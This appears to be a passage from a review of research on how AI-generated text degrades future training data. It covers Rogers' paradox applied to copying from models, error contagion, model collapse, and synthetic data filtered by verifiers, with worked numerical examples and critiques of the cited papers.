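The pool model assumes a steady supply of human text, but the people who write it can ask a model instead of finding things out themselves. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, analyses this with Rogers' paradox, which Alan Rogers published in 1988. Rogers imagined a changing world in which some people put effort into learning what is true and others copy them. Copying spreads because it takes less effort, but as more people copy, more of what they copy is out of date. It stops spreading when copiers do no better than learners, and by then the population is no better off than if nobody had copied.

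In Le's version, the copiers ask a language model, and the next model trains on what everybody writes. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, minus 0.3 for the effort of finding it. Learners are always right, so they gain 0.7. People who ask the model spend no effort, so their average gain equals its accuracy. People switch to whichever option gains them more, so the model's accuracy settles at 70%. A better training method would not change this, because a more accurate model would attract more users, leaving fewer people to supply new knowledge to its successor.

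The equilibrium also determines how much new knowledge the training text needs. If 5% of facts change between one model and the next, and *g* is the share of the text written by people who found out the facts themselves, then

new accuracy = 0.95 × (*g* + (1 − *g*) × old accuracy)

With both accuracies at 0.7, *g* is about 12%. If models write half of the training text directly, about 25% of people have to keep finding things out. If copying loses some facts, some people must do so even when no facts change.

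Le finds that checking answers resolves the paradox if the cost of checking is low. If people can check an answer at a cost of 0.05, and look for the right one themselves when it fails the check, accuracy and the average gain both settle at about 93%. With these numbers, checking is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.21. But this assumes that checks are never wrong, whereas the readers and physicians in the experiments on human editing often accepted false answers with sources in front of them. The conclusion that nobody benefits from the language model also assumes that everyone has the same costs. If costs differ, people with high learning costs do benefit.

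Le checked these equilibria only by simulation, without trained models or real users, but did test the part of the theory about copying on trained models. Le wrote texts about 2,000 fictional people, each living in one of 50 cities, and trained OPT-125m, a small language model, over ten generations. Each generation's training text was 30% new and 70% written by the previous generation. When nobody moved, the later generations gave the correct city for 19% of people, compared with 55% for models trained only on new text. When 40% of people moved between generations, accuracy fell to 12%, and 8% of answers named a former city. For people whom the text mentioned moderately often, Le's equations predicted accuracy to within about two percentage points on average, using values measured when nobody moved.

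Each of these generations started from the original OPT-125m. When Le instead continued training the previous generation, accuracy was much higher, at 65% when nobody moved and 28% when 40% did. But in the changing world, 21% of the model's answers were out of date. A developer who updates an existing model should therefore test it specifically on facts that have changed.

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, add the possibility that relying on AI weakens people's own thinking. They assume this, and also that data quality depends on human ability and is lowered by AI content, and that models improve with better data and get worse with synthetic data. In their simulation, human ability, data quality and model performance all improve when reliance on AI is low, and level off when reliance is moderate and people keep correcting the data. When reliance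 is high, human ability and data quality fall.

The equations in the simulation don't support the paper's claim that the good equilibrium becomes unstable at a critical level of reliance. For any fixed level of reliance above zero, they have a single, stable equilibrium. Human ability at that equilibrium falls smoothly as reliance rises, and the threshold in the simulation is only the point where the curve for data quality bends most sharply. Wu and colleagues present the model as a framework for studying possible feedback and did not fit it to data, so its threshold doesn't show how much reliance is safe.

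In *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (Bos and Bosi, 2026), the question is whether errors die out or keep growing. People receive information from each other and from an AI system, which retrains partly on the average error in society. Errors grow without limit if

(1 − *v*) × (*A*(1 − *m*) + *m*(1 − *k*)) > 1

where *v* is the share of errors that people remove by verification or forgetting, *A* is how much the network amplifies errors, *m* is the share of information from AI, and *k* is the share of the AI's errors that a filter removes before they spread. Suppose *v* is 20%, *m* is 40%, *A* is 1.5 and there is no filter. The left side is then 0.8 × (0.9 + 0.4) = 1.04, so errors grow. Filtering out more than an eighth of the AI's errors would stop this.

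Bos and Bosi's formula implies that a society that would be stable without AI needs no additional filtering as it relies more on AI, although they conclude that it does. A society without AI is stable if (1 − *v*)*A* is below 1. Introducing AI replaces part of *A* with a number no larger than 1, so the left side stays below 1. In the example, errors would grow even faster without AI, since 0.8 × 1.5 is 1.2. The results are mathematical and untested on data, and they mainly show how much the outcome depends on whether people amplify errors faster than they remove them.

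### Training on model output

Repeated training on model output can also make models lose knowledge, which researchers call model collapse. Rare content disappears first, and the output becomes less varied. In Le's simplest test, a program that predicts each word from the two before it lost four-fifths of its rare words after twelve generations of training only on its own output.

*Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (Gillman, Freeman and colleagues, 2024) proposed correcting generated data before training on it. Its theorem assumes an ideal corrector, which moves the model's output towards that of the best model of its type. If the model starts close to that best model and the share of generated data is not too large, each generation's model stays close to the best one. If the corrector mixes the two models' outputs equally, correction halves the factor that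 limits how much of the initial error survives each generation.

Anyone who had an ideal corrector would already have the best model, so Gillman and colleagues used a physics simulator as a substitute. They trained a model to generate human movements and corrected its output with the simulator. After 50 generations, the corrected model still produced realistic movements, while the uncorrected one had collapsed. Correction prevented collapse even when there was as much generated data as real data. The method relied on the simulator's accurate model of how bodies can move, and no comparable simulator exists for facts such as the date a hotel opened.

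Researchers in the same period disagreed about whether developers can avoid collapse just by keeping their old data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued in 2024 that they can, if they add each generation's output to the earlier data instead of replacing that data. Le's test partly supports this argument. The program lost no rare words when it kept all its past training text, but its perplexity on human text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, still rose by 30% to 40%.

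Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) agree in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* that adding data can keep the error within a limit, but point out that this doesn't improve the model. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as preventing decline, since an error can stay within a limit and still be larger than it was at first. Keeping old data could also preserve outdated claims, such as that Elizabeth II is the queen.

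### Training on verified output

Yi and colleagues studied what happens when a model trains only on generated examples that a verifier, either a person or a stronger model, has accepted. They analysed this mathematically for linear regression, which estimates how strongly one quantity depends on others. The verifier accepts an example if it is close enough to what the verifier expects.

Over many rounds, with enough accepted examples, the model's estimate moves to the centre of the verifier's beliefs, whether or not that is the truth. A stricter verifier gets it there faster but doesn't change where it ends up. Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier believes it is 11, and the model starts at 8 and moves half of the remaining distance towards 11 in each round:

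| Round | Model's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 10.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 10.63 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 10.81 | 0.81 |

After the first two rounds the error grows towards 1, so a developer who tested only those rounds would wrongly expect further improvement. If the verifier's value had been correct, the model would have continued to approach the truth. If it had been 15, the model would have ended up worse than it began. Yi and colleagues call the first case mildly biased, the second unbiased and the third strongly biased, and consider mild bias the most realistic.

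Their experiments agree with the theory, at least for early gains. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then for 40 rounds on its own output, keeping only the 10% of images that a verifier rated most realistic. On a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, the generator reached 21.2, close to the 17.6 of one trained on 60,000 real digits. The verifier had been trained on those 60,000 digits, so it passed on information that the generator lacked. With verifiers trained on fewer images, the improvement stopped early or reversed.

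In another experiment, SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, summarised news articles and was retrained on the best eighth of its summaries. Its score rose for several rounds and then levelled off, but stayed about the same when the model was retrained without selection. This is only weak evidence about factual accuracy, because both the selection and the score used word overlap with human summaries. A summary can share most of its words with a human one and still give the wrong date. The selection also needed a human summary of every article, which developers usually don't have for new text.

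*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) examines how a verifier's strictness affects the error in the accepted examples and the number left to train on, but again only for linear regression. For language models that generate factual statements, it is still uncertain how quickly a verifier's mistakes would spread through training.

Where a verifier gets its information seems to matter more than how much it rejects. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), a model screens its own solutions before training on them. It infers the question from the answer and compares it with the original, looks for factual, arithmetic and logical errors, and judges whether the solution is complete and correct. The model repeats each check, and a solution must pass every time. This can catch reasoning errors, but a model that has learned a false birthday will probably approve it every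 time. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) notes that errors tend to reinforce themselves when a model trains mainly on its own output without a lasting outside signal.

Selecting text because it looks plausible can be worse than selecting it at random. When Le trained OPT-125m for ten generations on the half of its output that it rated most probable, the training text kept 5% of its rare words, compared with 57% when the half was chosen at random. A model assigns low probability to rare facts even when they are true, so this filter removes the information that the model most needs from outside.

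An editor's corrections add outside information only where she consulted a source or already knew the answer. If she works from an outdated handbook, training on her corrections will teach the model the handbook's errors, and a test based on the same handbook will still show an improvement. Developers therefore need a test set that someone else has checked against other sources, and need to run it after every round of training because early gains can reverse.
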